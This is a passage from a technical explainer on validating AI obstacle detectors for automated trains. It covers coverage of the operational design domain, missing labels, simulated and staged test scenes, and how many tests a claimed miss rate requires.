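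V = √(χ² ÷ n).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D grows sharply when the data lack values that the target includes. Cramér's V is based on the chi-squared statistic χ² but removes the influence of the sample size n. An ordinary chi-squared test was useless here because, with 1.97 million simulated states, it rejected even data that matched their target almost perfectly.

A parameter passes if every bin contains at least one sample, D is below 0.15 and V is below 0.20. Half of the eight parameters passed:

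| System | Parameter | Bins with data | D | V | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Vertical | Own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 | No |
| Vertical | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Horizontal | Distance | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Horizontal | Bearing | 99% | 1.12 | 0.28 | No |
| Horizontal | Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 | No |
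| Horizontal | Intruder's speed | 100% | 0.04 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Horizontal | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 | Yes |

Data can fill most of the bins and still be distributed differently from the target. For relative altitude, the data reached 90% of the bins but were concentrated near zero, while the target was much broader. The target may be too broad, since the researchers chose it by expert judgement and concede that real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences.

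A test set must match the proportions of conditions found in service to estimate how often a system will fail there, but such a set is inefficient for finding rare kinds of missed detection. If it snows during 2% of a railway's operating hours, a representative set of 1,000 images contains about 20 with snow, and perhaps none of those 20 shows a crouching person.

### Aviation's second step: every relevant combination

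The second step addresses such gaps. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the vertical system. Their bins initially give 55.3 million combinations. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice to the pilot leaves

100 altitudes × 32 vertical speeds × 60 times = 192,000.

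They then remove states from which a collision appears impossible. With τ minutes until closest approach and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, the aircraft can come within 100 feet of each other only if their altitude difference is at most

h(τ) = 100 + 3,200 × τ feet,

up to the limit of 1,500 feet in this ODD. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer.

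The existing simulations covered 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. Coverage had been 3.4% before the exclusions, which removed many of the simulated states. The low figure is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for coverage. The useful output is a list of the missing combinations, which developers can turn into new simulations.

The method requires more than all-pairs coverage, and EASA also anticipates this in its guidance. Before any exclusions, covering every pair of values across the three remaining parameters would take at least 100 × 60 = 6,000 cases instead of 192,000.

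Stefani and colleagues state that the exclusions preserve every safety-relevant combination. This holds only if the network gives sensible advice in the excluded states. Suppose one aircraft is below another and descending, so the two are moving apart. If the network wrongly advises its pilot to climb, it can create the danger that the exclusion rules out. An equivalent rule for trains would skip scenes with a clear track because there is nothing to hit, and the tests would then miss false alarms.

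The two studies do not yet form a complete loop. They use different parameter ranges, and half the parameters in the first study failed the check that should come before the second step. Neither study measured whether filling the gaps reveals more faults.

Transferring the method to object detection would also take more work. The aircraft networks receive numbers such as altitude and speed, so the other aircraft is already in their input and they cannot miss it as a detector can. The binning method covers only parameters that developers can place on a scale. They can represent time of day as brightness, but object type has no natural order, and it is one of the properties most likely to affect whether a detector misses an object.

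### From a covered case to a visible miss

Stefani and colleagues stress that a combination counts as covered once one test falls within it, whether or not the system behaves correctly. They refer to a model by the software researcher Jeffrey Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches the output. Similarly, a detector test reveals a missed object only if the scene is in the test set, the detector misses the object in that image and a label shows that the object was there.

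The last condition often fails in widely used datasets. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), reviewers checked 600 images from each of three collections and counted the objects that the labels omitted:

| Dataset | Objects reviewed | Missing from the original labels | Missing from the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 5,908 | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 2,072 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
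| COCO | 4,666 | 13.1% | 6.1% |

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 objects and, as in KITTI, 415 of them have no label. A detector that finds 500 of the labelled objects and none of the others has a measured recall of 85%, but it has found only half of the objects. The error could be this large if people and detectors tend to overlook the same distant or half-hidden objects.

Missing labels distort coverage too. If an image in the set shows a person crouching in the snow but nobody labelled the person, a program that calculates coverage from the labels does not count that combination. Developers can find some of these gaps by reviewing images in which the detector reports an object that has no label, but this review cannot find a person whom both the detector and the labellers missed.

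## Generating test scenes from the ontology

If the test images show no person crouching in snow at twilight, photographing one would require a closed track, a locomotive, an actor and the right weather. In *KI-LOK*, their final report on the project, Großmann, Kharma and colleagues (2024) describe Perception-Lab, a simulator that generates such images instead. They built it at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, after finding that existing train simulators did not meet their requirements for testing perception systems.

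### From test case to labelled image

The tool chain has six steps:

1. A program draws abstract test cases from the ontology and leaves out combinations that violate its constraints.
2. It chooses a concrete value for each property and writes the scene to a file. The file sets the time of day, the strength of rain, snow, wind and fog, the course of the tracks and the position of each object.
3. The simulator, which uses the game engine Unreal Engine 5, places 3D models according to the file. It also adds side effects, such as puddles or snow settling on objects.
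4. A virtual train drives along the track while the simulator renders images from its viewpoint. With each image it exports a segmentation map, which assigns every pixel to an object, and a depth map.
5. An image generator can make the result more realistic. This step is optional.
6. The detector processes the images, and an evaluation program compares its output with the exported maps. The result can guide changes to the next scenes.

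Nobody has to draw boxes by hand, because the position of every object is in the scene file.

In this invented example, the missing test case has the abstract values in the middle column below. The program could turn them into the scene on the right.

| Property | Abstract value | Concrete scene |
|---|---|---|
| Object type | Crouching or lying person | Crouching adult in a dark jacket |
| Distance | 60 to 100 m | 80 m |
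| Weather | Snowfall | Moderate snow, light wind, thick cloud |
| Light | Twilight | Shortly after sunset |
| Occlusion | 10% to 50% | A parked wagon hides about 40% of the person |
| Position | On the train's track | Between the rails |
| Background | Parked wagons | A row of wagons on the outside of a curve |

The curve is there because of the occlusion. On straight track, anything that hides a person between the rails from a camera on the train must itself stand in the train's path. On a curve, the line of sight to a person d metres ahead cuts across the inside of the bend by up to d² ÷ (8R) metres, where R is the radius. If wagons on the inner track stand 3 metres from the centre of the train's own track, they can hide someone 80 metres ahead only if

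80² ÷ (8R) > 3, so R < 267 metres.

A program that picks the radius without this rule will produce many scenes with the person in full view. It could detect these scenes by rendering each one with and without the inner wagons and counting the pixels that show the person. If adding the wagons reduces the count from 250 to 150, the person is 40% hidden and the scene belongs to the intended test case.

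The case leaves other details open, such as a person's clothes. In the KI-LOK ontology, these can be plain, floral, checked or camouflaged, or a uniform. Ten renderings of the case can therefore differ in clothing, which may affect the detector.

Every object also needs a 3D model. Großmann and colleagues list trees, people, cars and signals as the objects a scene file can place beside the tracks and masts. They say the list is easy to extend. It does not include the parked wagons needed for this example, or animals, drag shoes or mattresses, so someone would have to model them. The class "other obstacle" is even harder to cover, because the simulator can only include objects that someone thought to model.

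### Turning a mask into a box

The segmentation map marks the exact pixels that show the person, and the labelled box is the smallest rectangle around those pixels. A partly hidden person can have two correct boxes, one around the visible part and one around the whole body, so the test has to use the same convention as the detector's training data.

This difference can make a test record a miss even though the detector found the person. With the camera assumed earlier for small objects, a crouching person 80 metres away is about 16 pixels wide and 25 high. If a wagon hides 40% of the width, the visible part is about 10 pixels wide. A detection box that exactly fits this part overlaps the whole-body box by 62%, enough for the usual 50% rule. If the detector places the box four pixels too low, the overlap falls to 48%, and the test records both a missed person and a false detection.

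### Staged recordings in Görlitz

Filming actors on a closed track provides real images of situations that would be too dangerous to stage on a working railway. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings made on 24 April 2024 at a railway test centre in Görlitz, Germany. The dataset has 12,205 frames with 33,556 boxes around people. The actors include children and elderly people. Some wear warning jackets, one lies on the tracks and another wears a kangaroo costume.

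The frames come from 61 video sequences of about 200 frames each, so the number of independent encounters is much smaller than the number of images. All the recordings come from one April day at one site, so they cannot represent a year's weather, and none were made at night. The scene with a crouching person in snow at twilight would need another recording session.

For safety, the train always moved away from the actors. This makes no difference to a detector that processes single frames, but Tagiew and colleagues warn against using the videos to test software that relies on sequences from a forward-moving train. Playing the videos backwards would make the train appear to approach the actors, but the actors would also appear to walk backwards.

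They left the actors' faces unaltered because if every picture of a person contains a blurred patch, a network can learn to find the patch instead of the person. Generated images carry a similar risk, since a detector trained on pasted signs could learn to look for the edges of the paste.

### Obstacles taken from incident reports

Europe's Rail is developing a shared "data factory", a system for collecting, simulating and labelling railway sensor data. *Perform simulation with initial implementation of the Data Factory* (Neumaier, Garcia Olivares and colleagues, 2024) bases its simulations on real incidents, many of them reported by French train drivers. The obstacles listed include fallen trees, pallets, a car hanging from a bridge and iron rods attached to overhead wires. The team chose three obstacles for the simulation runs: a supermarket trolley, an overturned truck and rocks.

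The simulator places these objects in a digital copy of the railway in Hamburg and generates images from three cameras and data from one lidar. The objects do not move, and more detailed effects of rain and fog on the sensors are left for future work. The team reduced the sensor resolution to save computing time. Lower resolution can affect a test for missed objects, because halving an image's width and height leaves a trolley with a quarter of its pixels.

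The French team also discussed adding an exotic animal, such as a giraffe escaped from a zoo. They argued that it must be possible to detect anything that could create a dangerous situation, however improbable. A giraffe is easy to add to a simulator once somebody has suggested it.

### Image generators

A generator such as Stable Diffusion can produce a picture from a written description, without any 3D models. But the picture has no labels and may not match the description. A prompt for a crouching person 80 metres away could produce a standing person at 30 metres, and someone would have to check and label every image. Großmann and colleagues also cite research in which generated images often contained mainly common features, which is a disadvantage when searching for rare cases.

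Perception-Lab therefore uses the generator only to rework a rendered image. The generator receives the image, its segmentation and depth maps, which keep objects roughly in place, and a text description that sets the style. In one example, the generator made four versions of the same rendered scene from different descriptions.

This can make the labels less reliable. If the generator turns a small, dark figure into a bush, the segmentation map still records a person, and a detector that correctly finds no one is scored as having missed a person. The risk is probably greatest for distant and half-hidden people, who cover few pixels. Developers can look at the images behind reported misses, but they also need to check a sample of the passes, because the generator may have made a person easier to find.

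Großmann and colleagues found little benefit in CycleGAN, an older method that can turn a summer picture into a winter one. Their simulator can already change the season and light, and it labels the result exactly.

### Knowing the right answer

To count a miss, a test needs to know which objects the detector should have reported. Software testers call this the oracle problem. How much is known depends on where the image comes from:

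| Test image | Known in advance | Misses the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered scene | Every object placed in it | Any placed object |
| Real photograph with a pasted object | The pasted object | The pasted object |
| Labelled recording | Objects that people labelled | Labelled objects |
| Altered photograph without labels | The detector's answer for the original | Objects found before the change and lost after it |

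The last row describes metamorphic testing, which KI-LOK also tried. Testers darken an image or add artificial rain and require that the detector's answer stay the same:

D(T(x)) = D(x),

where x is the original image, T the change and D the detector's output. This needs no labels, so testers can use any number of ordinary recordings.

Suppose the original images show 100 people and the detector finds 80. After darkening, it finds 70 of the same people and nobody new. The test reveals the ten people the detector lost, but not the 20 it missed both times, because the two results agree on them. The test measures how sensitive the detector is to darkness, so a detector that never finds anybody would pass on every image.

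The rule also requires a change that does not affect the correct answer. Mirroring an image does not change whether it shows a person, but it reverses the slope of a "track free" signal. Heavy artificial fog can hide a person completely, in which case the detector should change its answer.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a correct response to a rendered scene. For example, the segmentation map may record three visible pixels of a person's sleeve, which no detector could reasonably recognise. If the scene contains a mattress, which is not on the detector's class list, the test should check whether the whole perception system reports an obstacle there, under any name.

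### Searching for misses

When there are thousands of possible scenes, developers can use each result to choose the next scene to render. Großmann and colleagues built their interface for this kind of search. It works because the detector's confidence often falls gradually before a miss. Its confidence score for a person may fall from 0.9 to 0.6 before dropping below the threshold, and the simulator's labels show which box belongs to that person.

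A simple search algorithm changes one property at a time:

1. Render a starting scene and record the detector's confidence in the object. If no box matches the object, the value is 0.
2. Render the scene again with each other value of the first property, such as rain, snowfall and fog instead of dry weather.
3. Keep the value with the lowest confidence and go on to the next property.
4. If the confidence falls below the detector's threshold, save the scene as a miss.
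5. After the last property, start again from a different scene.

In a hypothetical run, a crouching person 80 metres away in dry daylight scores 0.84. Snowfall lowers the score to 0.71, twilight to 0.55 and partial occlusion to 0.41. The last score is below the threshold of 0.5, so it counts as a miss. The search finds it after rendering the starting scene and seven variations.

One pass through all seven shunting-yard properties takes 22 images, the starting scene plus 21 alternative values. Random sampling without repeats needs on average (10,368 + 1) ÷ (K + 1) images to find the first miss, if the detector fails in K of the 10,368 combinations:

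| Combinations that fail | Average number of random images until the first miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 5,185 |
| 10 | About 943 |
| 324 | About 32 |

The search has a much larger advantage when failures are rare than when they are common. The count of 22 images also assumes the best case, in which each property lowers the score regardless of the others. If the score stays at 0.9 until snow, twilight and occlusion occur together, changing one property at a time doesn't show which changes bring the scene closer to a failure. Evolutionary algorithms can do better here because they keep a group of promising scenes and recombine their properties, but they need more images.

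Großmann and colleagues do not compare search with random sampling, so it is unclear how much the search helps. They describe another possible guide, pixel-wise testing, for networks that assign a class to every pixel. It uses the network's activations to estimate how likely a small image patch is to cause an error, and testers can then look for more patches that are likely to cause errors.

A large number of misses can make a search look more successful than it is. Suppose the 324 failing combinations are exactly those with a person crouching more than 34 metres away in rain, snow or fog, at twilight or night. Once a search has found one of them, 10 of the 21 scenes that differ from it in a single property will also fail. All eleven misses come from the same weakness. The proportion of misses among the tested scenes is also not the miss rate in normal service.

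Without limits, a search will also soon settle on unrealistic scenes, such as an almost entirely hidden person in dense fog at night. Requiring a minimum number of visible pixels helps exclude people who are mostly hidden, but fog needs its own limit because the segmentation map records a person's pixels even if the fog makes them indistinguishable from the background.

### Whether rendered misses are real

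The main objection to generated tests is that the detector may miss a rendered person because the rendering is poor, or detect a rendered person when it would miss a real one in the same scene. Perception-Lab revealed misread signals and a general failure of detection in unusual light. Light is difficult to simulate, so poor rendering may have caused some of these failures.

Großmann and colleagues report that several networks trained on real images processed the simulated ones successfully, and they ran experiments to determine what quality the images need. The networks' success shows that the images are realistic enough for object recognition, but not that the networks would miss the same objects in reality. Their report gives no detection rates for matching real and simulated scenes. Neumaier and colleagues call their simulated data a reliable substitute for real data, although they list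 validation against real data as a next step.

Results can change a lot even between two sets of real railway images. For another part of the data factory, Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, fine-tuned two copies of Faster R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO's everyday photographs. One copy was fine-tuned on OSDaR23, a set of recordings from Hamburg, and the other on RailGoerl24. In scenes held back from the same dataset, fine-tuning raised average precision at 75% overlap by 181% for OSDaR23 and 180% for RailGoerl24.

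An evaluation added in 2026 tested the detectors on new recordings by Deutsche Bahn. By the same measure, the copy trained on OSDaR23 was now 3% worse than the original detector, and the copy trained on RailGoerl24 was 9% better. The table gives average precision by class, averaged over overlap requirements from 50% to 95% unless stated otherwise.

| Detector | People | People, 50% overlap | Trains |
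|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.345 | 0.617 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on OSDaR23 | 0.281 | 0.437 | 0.027 |
| Fine-tuned on RailGoerl24 | 0.356 | 0.596 | No such class in the data |

Unlike the trains in OSDaR23, those in the new recordings are far away and in the dark. The original detector found none of the trains in the new recordings, and fine-tuning helped only slightly. Neither the original detector nor the copy trained on RailGoerl24 found the two bicycles in the new recordings. Two examples are too few for a conclusion. The large improvement in bicycle detection measured on RailGoerl24 is also weak evidence, because bicycles appear in only two of its videos, which are similar.

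These figures show that a large gain on one set of real images can disappear on another, although they are not miss rates, because average precision reflects both misses and false detections. Rendered images differ from real ones in further ways, such as surfaces, sensor noise and how people move, so results on rendered images need at least as much checking.

### Comparing matched scenes

Developers could measure the gap directly by rebuilding real scenes in the simulator and running the same detector on both versions. Here is an invented result for 200 pairs of images, each with one person:

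| | Found in the rendered image | Missed in the rendered image |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in the real image** | 145 | 15 |
| **Missed in the real image** | 15 | 25 |

The detector has the same 20% miss rate on rendered and real images, but it does not always miss the same people. Of the 40 people it missed in the simulator, it found 15 in the real images, and it missed 15 others in the real images whom it had found in the simulator. Comparing only the averages would hide these differences. The rendered tests are still useful, because a person missed in the simulator has a 63% chance of being missed in reality, compared with 9% for a person found in the simulator.

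RailGoerl24 would suit such a test. Tagiew and colleagues also scanned part of the site with a laser, collecting about 384 million points for reconstructing the terrain. They suggest that developers of image generators use the dataset to improve their systems. However, the dataset could not show whether the simulator handles snow or darkness correctly, because the recordings come from a single day in April and contain no night scenes.

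Several methods may narrow the gap. The KI-LOK team used real photographs to make its 3D signal models, and the image generator can add realistic textures. Perception-Lab can show the detector's output for the plain rendering and the reworked versions side by side. If the detector misses an object in all of them, one style of rendering is less likely to be the cause. But if the 3D model is posed in an impossible crouch, every version shares that error, and only a real image can reveal it.

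### After a miss

After finding a miss, developers can re-render the scene with one property changed at a time to identify the cause. If the miss matters for safety, they can stage and record the scene to check whether the miss also occurs in reality. For the crouching person, an actor on a closed track would be enough to test most of the properties, but tests in snow might have to wait for suitable weather.

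Retraining is the usual remedy. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Data Factory* (2022) describes a "data loop" in which new recordings and simulated images continually add to the training data. *Towards the Application of Operational Design Domain Based Scene Generation* (Mersmann, Betz and colleagues, 2024) proposes virtual scenes for training railway perception systems. If developers train and test with the same simulator, the detector can learn quirks of the simulated images and pass the next test without improving on real ones. Developers should keep some real images for testing only and also repeat the old tests. Fine-tuning on OSDaR23 made the detector slightly better at finding trains in the new recordings but worse at finding people.

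Until a better detector is ready, the operator can restrict the ODD. The operator cannot exclude crouching people from it, but can lower the speed or stop automated shunting in snowfall at twilight. The locomotive from the earlier example needs 34 metres to brake at 25 km/h, but only about 12 at 15 km/h. If the detector misses the person at 30 metres but reliably finds them at 20, the lower speed leaves 8 metres, or about two seconds, for the system to react.

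Some misses also show that the ontology needs a new property. For example, the variations may show that the detector misses crouching people only when their clothes are nearly the same colour as the ballast. Other test cases may then have passed only because the simulator happened to use a bright jacket. The developers would add contrast with the background to the ontology and regenerate those cases, including the ones with standing people, animals and drag shoes.

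## How many tests a claimed miss rate needs

A search through generated scenes can show that a detector misses crouching people in snow. How often such misses will occur in service also depends on how often people crouch on the track and how often it snows. A test set that contains every case in the ontology can therefore still give the wrong miss rate.

### Two testers, two results

Wiesbrock illustrates the problem with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It classifies 95% of cats correctly but only 85% of dogs. The supplier promises a customer in Germany 90% accuracy, and two testers check the promise with 1,000 images each.

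| Test images | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester B | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Actual mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Both testers included both animals and counted correctly, but neither used the German ratio of about three dogs to four cats. More images in the same proportions would not correct this. With 100,000 images, tester B would get 86% again, with a smaller margin of error.

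Combinatorial test sets have the same weakness, because their values are chosen to cover combinations rather than to match how often each value occurs in operation. A set that covers all pairs may show snow in a quarter of its scenes even if it snows during only 2% of operating hours.

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) measured this effect on two networks in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. For an object detector trained on COCO, combinatorial test sets gave different results from randomly drawn images. For a network that classifies pictures of pedestrians, the developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%. Selecting test images uniformly across the categories gave a clearly different figure. Matching the frequency of each label gave a figure much closer to the developer's, even when the researchers estimated the frequencies from public statistics and their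 own experience. Also accounting for dependencies between labels brought the figure closer still.

The test images came from the network's training data. The experiment therefore shows that a realistic mix can reproduce the developer's figure, but not that the figure holds for new images.

### An ontology with probabilities

Wiesbrock's remedy is the probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), an environment ontology with a probability of occurrence for each abstract test case. If P(c) is the probability that an encounter belongs to case c, and m(c) is the detector's miss rate in that case, then

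miss rate in service = sum of P(c) × m(c) over all cases c.

Nobody could enter 10,368 probabilities by hand for the shunting yard and keep them up to date. Wiesbrock therefore has developers enter much less and leaves the rest to a program:

1. For each property, the developers enter how often each value occurs, regardless of all other properties. These are the marginal probabilities. They can come from weather records or railway statistics, for example.
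2. The developers state which properties depend on each other, either as a logical rule ("no snow when it is warm") or as a rough relation ("faster lines have gentler curves").
3. The program computes a full distribution that keeps all the marginal probabilities and follows the stated dependencies as closely as possible.
4. It stores the result as a Bayesian network, which chooses one property after another, each with probabilities that depend on earlier choices. The program can then draw any number of random test cases from it.

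Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time. The table compares the distribution if cold and snow were independent with the one that follows from the rule about snow.

| Combination | If independent | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, snow | 1.5% | 5% |
| Cold, no snow | 28.5% | 25% |
| Warm, snow | 3.5% | 0% |
| Warm, no snow | 66.5% | 70% |

The marginal probabilities are the same in both columns, but the rule raises the share of cold scenes that contain snow from one in twenty to one in six.

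For rough relations, the program uses optimal transport, a method that finds the distribution with the smallest average distance from the stated relation. Suppose half of all track sections belong to urban lines and half to high-speed lines, and 30% of all sections have tight curves. If the stated relation is that faster lines have gentler curves, the program assigns all the tight curves to urban lines. Real lines don't follow the relation this exactly, so developers can add noise. A combination d classes away from the relation then gets a weight of exp(−β × d²), and the program rescales the result until the marginal probabilities are correct again. One class away, the weight is 0.37 for β = 1, while for β = 0.1 it is 0.90 and the two properties are almost independent.

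Overlooking a dependency between properties can make the estimated miss rate badly wrong. Suppose 10% of the people on the track are crouching, 10% of encounters happen at dusk, and the detector misses exactly the people who crouch at dusk. It misses 1% of people if crouching and dusk are independent, but 10% if staff crouch only to couple wagons and do so only at dusk. The marginal probabilities are correct in both cases, so checking them would not reveal the error.

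A real PEON would need much more data than Wiesbrock's published model, which assumes uniform distributions for the moving objects and leaves out all dependencies between them, such as cars slowing down before a crossing.

### Reweighting tests that already exist

Developers who already have test results do not need to start again. They can assign each test image to a case in the PEON, calculate the miss rate for each case and combine these rates using the PEON's probabilities. In this invented example, they tested three groups of cases equally often:

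| People on the track | Share in service | Tests | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, clear weather | 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Standing, snow or fog | 9% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Crouching | 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The detector missed 360 of 3,000 people, or 12%. The reweighted rate is much lower:

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.65%.

Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because only a third of the tests cover the situation that makes up 90% of encounters. The 3,000 tests determine the overall rate about as precisely as 1,900 representative tests would. Wiesbrock points out that developers must therefore recalculate the statistical significance.

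The result also depends on how accurate the shares are. If 3% of people crouch instead of 1%, and the share standing in clear weather is correspondingly lower, the miss rate rises to 2.23%. Reweighting requires test data for every group. If the test set contains no crouching people, there is no miss rate to multiply by their share.

### Thirty thousand tests without a miss

With representative and independent tests, the number needed follows from a short calculation. If the true miss rate is p, the detector passes n tests without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below p at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

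n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

If the detector misses something during the test, it needs more tests to support the same claim.

| Misses in the test | Tests needed | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ p | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ p | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ p | 63,000 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ p | 105,000 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ p | 170,000 | 17 million |

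Developers have to fix the permitted number of misses before testing starts. If they repeat a failed test with new images until the detector passes, a detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. It is more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts.

Waiting for the encounters to happen in service takes too long if they are rare. At one person on the track per 10,000 hours, the rate assumed at the start, 30,000 encounters take 300 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 12 hours a day, would need almost 70 years to accumulate those hours. Most of the tests therefore have to use staged or generated scenes.

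### Giving a good detector a fair chance

A test that permits no misses often rejects a detector that meets the limit. If the true miss rate is half the limit, the detector passes 30,000 tests without a miss only 22% of the time. A larger test that permits some misses can separate good detectors from bad ones more reliably. Wiesbrock calculates its size with a standard formula from power analysis:

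n ≥ (z₁₋α × √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p − p₀)².

Here p₀ is the limit, p the miss rate that the developers expect, α the permitted risk of rejecting a good detector, and β the permitted risk of accepting one that misses p₀ of objects. The values z come from the normal distribution. If both risks are 5%, each z is 1.645, and for an expected rate of half the limit the formula gives

n ≈ 31.5 ÷ p₀,

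or 315,000 tests for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The detector passes if it misses no more than 22 objects.

| True miss rate | Passes 30,000 tests with no miss | Passes 315,000 tests with up to 22 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the limit | 0.2% | Almost never |
| At the limit | 5% | 5% |
| Half the limit | 22% | 95% |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% | Almost always |

The extra tests mainly protect the developers against an unlucky result. If they expect the detector's miss rate to be far below the limit, the smaller test may be the better choice.

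Wiesbrock also gives a simpler formula, n ≥ (z ÷ d)² × p̂, where p̂ is the observed miss rate and d is the permitted margin of error. At 95% confidence, it gives about 77,000 tests when p̂ and d are each half the limit. The formula is unsuitable when there are very few misses, because with no misses p̂ is zero and the formula requires no tests.

Wiesbrock and Großmann work through a less demanding case, a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. They calculate that supporting this claim requires 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. Their settings allow a 20% chance of accepting a false claim, which would be far too high for a safety function.

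Weijing Shi and colleagues proposed a way to estimate very low miss rates with far fewer tests. They start with a weaker threshold, at which errors are common, and tighten it in steps. At each step they estimate what share of the previous step's errors remain, then multiply the shares. For example, three shares of 1% give an error rate of 1 in a million, and each share is large enough to measure with a modest number of tests. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues object that the method ignores the network's internal structure. They also see no need to prove rates as low as 1 in a trillion, because they know of no current training method that can guarantee an error rate below 1%.

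### When 12,000 images count as 61

Neighbouring video frames are not independent tests. If every frame in a sequence gave the same result, RailGoerl24's 12,205 frames would count as only 61 tests, one for each sequence. A detector that missed nobody could then claim only a miss rate below 3 ÷ 61, or about 5%. Treating all frames as independent would suggest a rate below 0.025%.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. For sequences of m frames whose results have a correlation of ρ,

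effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With 200 frames per sequence and a correlation of 0.1, the set is worth about 580 tests.

Generated scenes can be just as repetitive. A simulator may render 30,000 scenes, but if it has only 20 models of people, each appears about 1,500 times. The detector may detect all 20 reliably and still miss people who look different.

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) consider independence the crucial problem of such tests. A tester may choose a person, a car and a tree as three different obstacles, but the network may process two of them in much the same way. Peleska and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the network gave it for the wrong reason. For example, a network that recognises a hat only by the face underneath may miss a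 hat on a table.

### A separate limit for each group

A system can meet the miss-rate limit on average and still miss some people dangerously often, as in Wiesbrock's example of light-skinned and dark-skinned people. He concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately, and cites the ban on discrimination in Germany's constitution.

To test a group, developers fix the relevant property in the PEON and draw all the others from their probabilities within that group:

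P(other properties | group) = P(group and other properties) ÷ P(group).

This keeps the circumstances typical of the group. Track workers, for example, may be on the line mostly at night and children mostly in the afternoon. Testing both groups under the average mix of light would misstate the miss rate for each.

The table shows the number of tests without a miss that a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires:

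| What the test should support | Tests |
|---|---|
| The average over all people | 30,000 |
| Each of ten groups, with 95% confidence per group | 300,000 |
| All ten groups at once, with 95% confidence overall | 530,000 |
| Each combination of 8 object types, 4 kinds of weather and 3 of light, with 95% confidence each | 2.9 million |

Small groups need targeted sampling. If a group accounts for 2% of encounters, a representative test set would need 1.5 million tests to include 30,000 from that group. At Wiesbrock's limit of 1 in 100 million, even targeted sampling requires 300 million tests per group.

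In their earlier paper, Wiesbrock and Großmann proposed a less demanding requirement, that the test set contain all skin colours equally often. This would not have exposed the problem in Wiesbrock's later example, where the two groups were already the same size. Equal group sizes help only if the testers also report a miss rate for each group.

### Errors of a kind not yet found

A PEON assigns probabilities only to cases someone has put in the ontology. Peleska and colleagues try to estimate how much a test may have overlooked, using the network itself to define the categories. Their network takes a whole image and outputs the types of obstacle in it, if any.

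They first calculate that an ordinary count would need 367,702 images to measure a miss rate of about 4% with an upper margin of error of 0.1 percentage points and 99.9% confidence. This is far more than 3 ÷ 0.04 = 75, because a network that misses 4% of obstacles will not pass a long test without a miss, and the test has to measure its miss rate precisely. A rate of 4% is acceptable here only because the train combines several redundant channels.

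An ordinary count does not show whether the test has triggered all the ways in which the network can fail. Peleska and colleagues therefore add the following steps:

1. They sort the training and validation images into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of small changes leads from one to the other without changing the network's answer at any point. Some classes contain correct answers, others misses or false alarms.
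2. They choose a batch size large enough for each batch of random images to hit every known error class at least once.
3. They test several batches. The average number of misses and its variation between batches give an upper limit for the miss rate.
4. If an image belongs to a new class, they add the class, enlarge the batches if necessary and continue testing.
5. At the end, they simulate how probable an undiscovered class could be without having appeared in the test. To be safe, they count every image in it as a miss.

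The worked example uses invented figures because no public set of real railway obstacles was available. It assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two present at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, making 330 error classes in total. It takes 52,617 images on average to encounter every class at least once, and batches of 90,000 always did so in simulations. Five such batches, or 450,000 images, give an estimated miss rate of 2.0%, with an upper limit of about 2.1%. An undiscovered class could account for at most about 1 image in 100,000.

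That last figure is reasonable for random images. If a class makes up 1 in 100,000 images, there is about a 1% chance that none of 450,000 images belongs to it.

Wiesbrock and Großmann object that the method assumes the training and validation data are complete and representative, so it cannot reveal an imbalance in them. They also doubt that complex images form a manageable number of classes. The demonstration they discuss used MNIST's handwritten digits, which are far simpler than railway scenes.

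The method partly answers the objection about the data, since it draws new test images and adds any new classes they reveal. But the new images also come from a collection. If that collection contains no mattresses, even a million random draws will not produce one, and the limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to the collection instead of the railway. Also, if the labels offer only ten types of obstacle and a labeller marks a picture of a mattress as "no obstacle", the method scores the network as correct when it misses the mattress.

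### Estimating how often something new appears

Records of real obstacles can show how often to expect a type that is not yet in them. The Good–Turing estimate, a method from statistics, needs only the number of types that occur exactly once:

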